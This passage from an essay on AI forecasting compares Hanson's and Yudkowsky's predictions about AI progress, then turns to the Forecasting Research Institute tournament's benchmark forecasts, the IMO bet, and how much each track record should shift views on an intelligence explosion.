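Hanson and Yudkowsky made no bet that time has settled, but their debate contains a number of side predictions about ordinary AI progress. On these they disagreed clearly enough for a comparison:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Leading systems learn from data and make no use of it |
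| Will uploaded human minds arrive before other AI? | Slightly more likely than not | No | AI is far ahead |
| Will AIs be able to share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | Only with great difficulty | Designs converged, and some sharing is routine |
| Will one project's improvements help its rivals? | Yes | Mostly not | Yes |
| Does AI need enormous computing power? | It matters a great deal | A 2008 desktop might run a human-level mind | Training the best models takes vast amounts |
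| Does AI need the knowledge humans have built up? | Yes | Much less, given a good design | Mixed |

Hanson did best on how the industry would develop. Nearly every leading system now uses neural networks, mostly of one type called the transformer, and an improvement to the transformer can help with language, images and speech. He had expected this because most technologies begin in many varieties and then settle on one.

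Some readers of the debate think this gives him too much credit. Developers still train most large models from scratch instead of reusing what older ones learned. Averaging two networks' internal settings can combine their skills, but generally only if both began as copies of the same network. Training one model on another's outputs is much easier, but it resembles teaching more than the exchange of thoughts that Yudkowsky had called difficult. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth on the narrow question of merging two unrelated minds.

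The record on computing power counts more clearly against Yudkowsky. Anyone who believed in 2008 that a desktop might be enough would not have expected the computing used in the largest training runs to double about every six months over the following decade. Yudkowsky has since suggested that researchers needed so much hardware because they were not clever enough to do without it. Nothing has refuted that, and better algorithms have reduced the computing power a given result requires. Some of his defenders add that today's researchers could have done more in 2008 with a few modern papers than with a shipment of modern chips. But even if a much better algorithm exists, his view did badly as a prediction of what would happen.

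The evidence on how much AI depends on human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view. Language models then became far more general by training on enormous amounts of human writing, as Hanson would have expected. More recently, developers have improved those models by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, which again reduces their dependence on human examples. Yudkowsky has also said that he foresaw how widely simple systems would generalise, but he did not clearly state this in the debate.

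Leaving the mixed result aside, Hanson leads three to two, which is weak evidence. If the better forecaster wins 60 percent of such disagreements, a lead of one raises the probability that Hanson is the better forecaster from 50 to 60 percent. The evidence is weaker still because the two questions about sharing are nearly the same, and whoever draws up such a list already knows the outcomes.

How each man reached his correct answers is more informative than the score. Hanson's correct forecasts about shared designs came from familiar economics, which is good evidence for his advice to use concepts that have worked elsewhere. Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc because of what was inside it. He argued that if someone replaced its English words with meaningless symbols, almost none of its apparent knowledge would remain. This evidence about the system's mechanism was more reliable than the opinion of the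 expert who had built it.

Some of these results count against the sudden, local intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky described, but not against one in which the whole industry speeds up together. If capability requires a great deal of hardware, an AI will find it harder to become overwhelmingly powerful in a week on whatever computers it can reach. If improvements spread between companies, one project is less likely to leave the rest behind.

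### The tournament's forecasts of AI

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. On AI, both groups expected too little. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models actually reached:

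| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |

The experts gave each outcome two to three and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. The three tests were not independent, because the same improvement in language models raised all three scores. Together they would favour the experts by about 17 to 1 if they were independent, but the real ratio is probably closer to that of a single test.

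Christiano and Yudkowsky's forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad had a similar outcome. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky had considered this at least twice as likely as Christiano did, so the result favours him by a factor of about two. AI reached this level in mathematics sooner than Christiano expected, but that doesn't show that progress will be sudden when AI does the research.

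Superforecasters who underestimated AI on these tests have a good reason to raise their forecasts of capability. They should also raise their 2.5 percent probability of explosive growth considerably if they chose it because they doubted that AI would become capable enough. But if they expected factories, regulations and customers to hold the economy back, the test scores give them little reason to change it. Moll and Imas, for example, predict single-digit growth even though they take the most optimistic view of capability.

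A long run of accurate forecasts shows that a forecaster understood the conditions at the time, which may not hold during an intelligence explosion. In Fermi's experiment, an observer who predicted after each pull of the rod that the neutron count would level off would have been right every time until the last. Such a record is evidence about an explosion only if the forecasts tested beliefs that would still matter during one, such as how much computing power AI needs or how quickly rivals copy an improvement.

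Hanson now thinks one of his disagreements with Yudkowsky has become decisive. As he recalls in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, it was about whether intelligence consists of a few general abilities or a very large number of particular ones. If a few general abilities are enough, AI that becomes superhuman at mathematics and programming should soon learn everything else; otherwise, developers will have to work through the economy's jobs one by one. Hanson bets on many particular abilities. Even if METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic is right, he doubts that gains mostly in those two fields would change society much in the near term.

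As evidence, Hanson says that economists would expect programmers' total pay to rise if AI had made them much more productive, and that it has not noticeably risen. But more productive programmers could earn less in total, because each program would need less labour and customers may not want enough extra software to make up the difference. A better test of his view would be to measure how much separate training AI needs to become good at jobs unlike programming, and whether that amount is falling.
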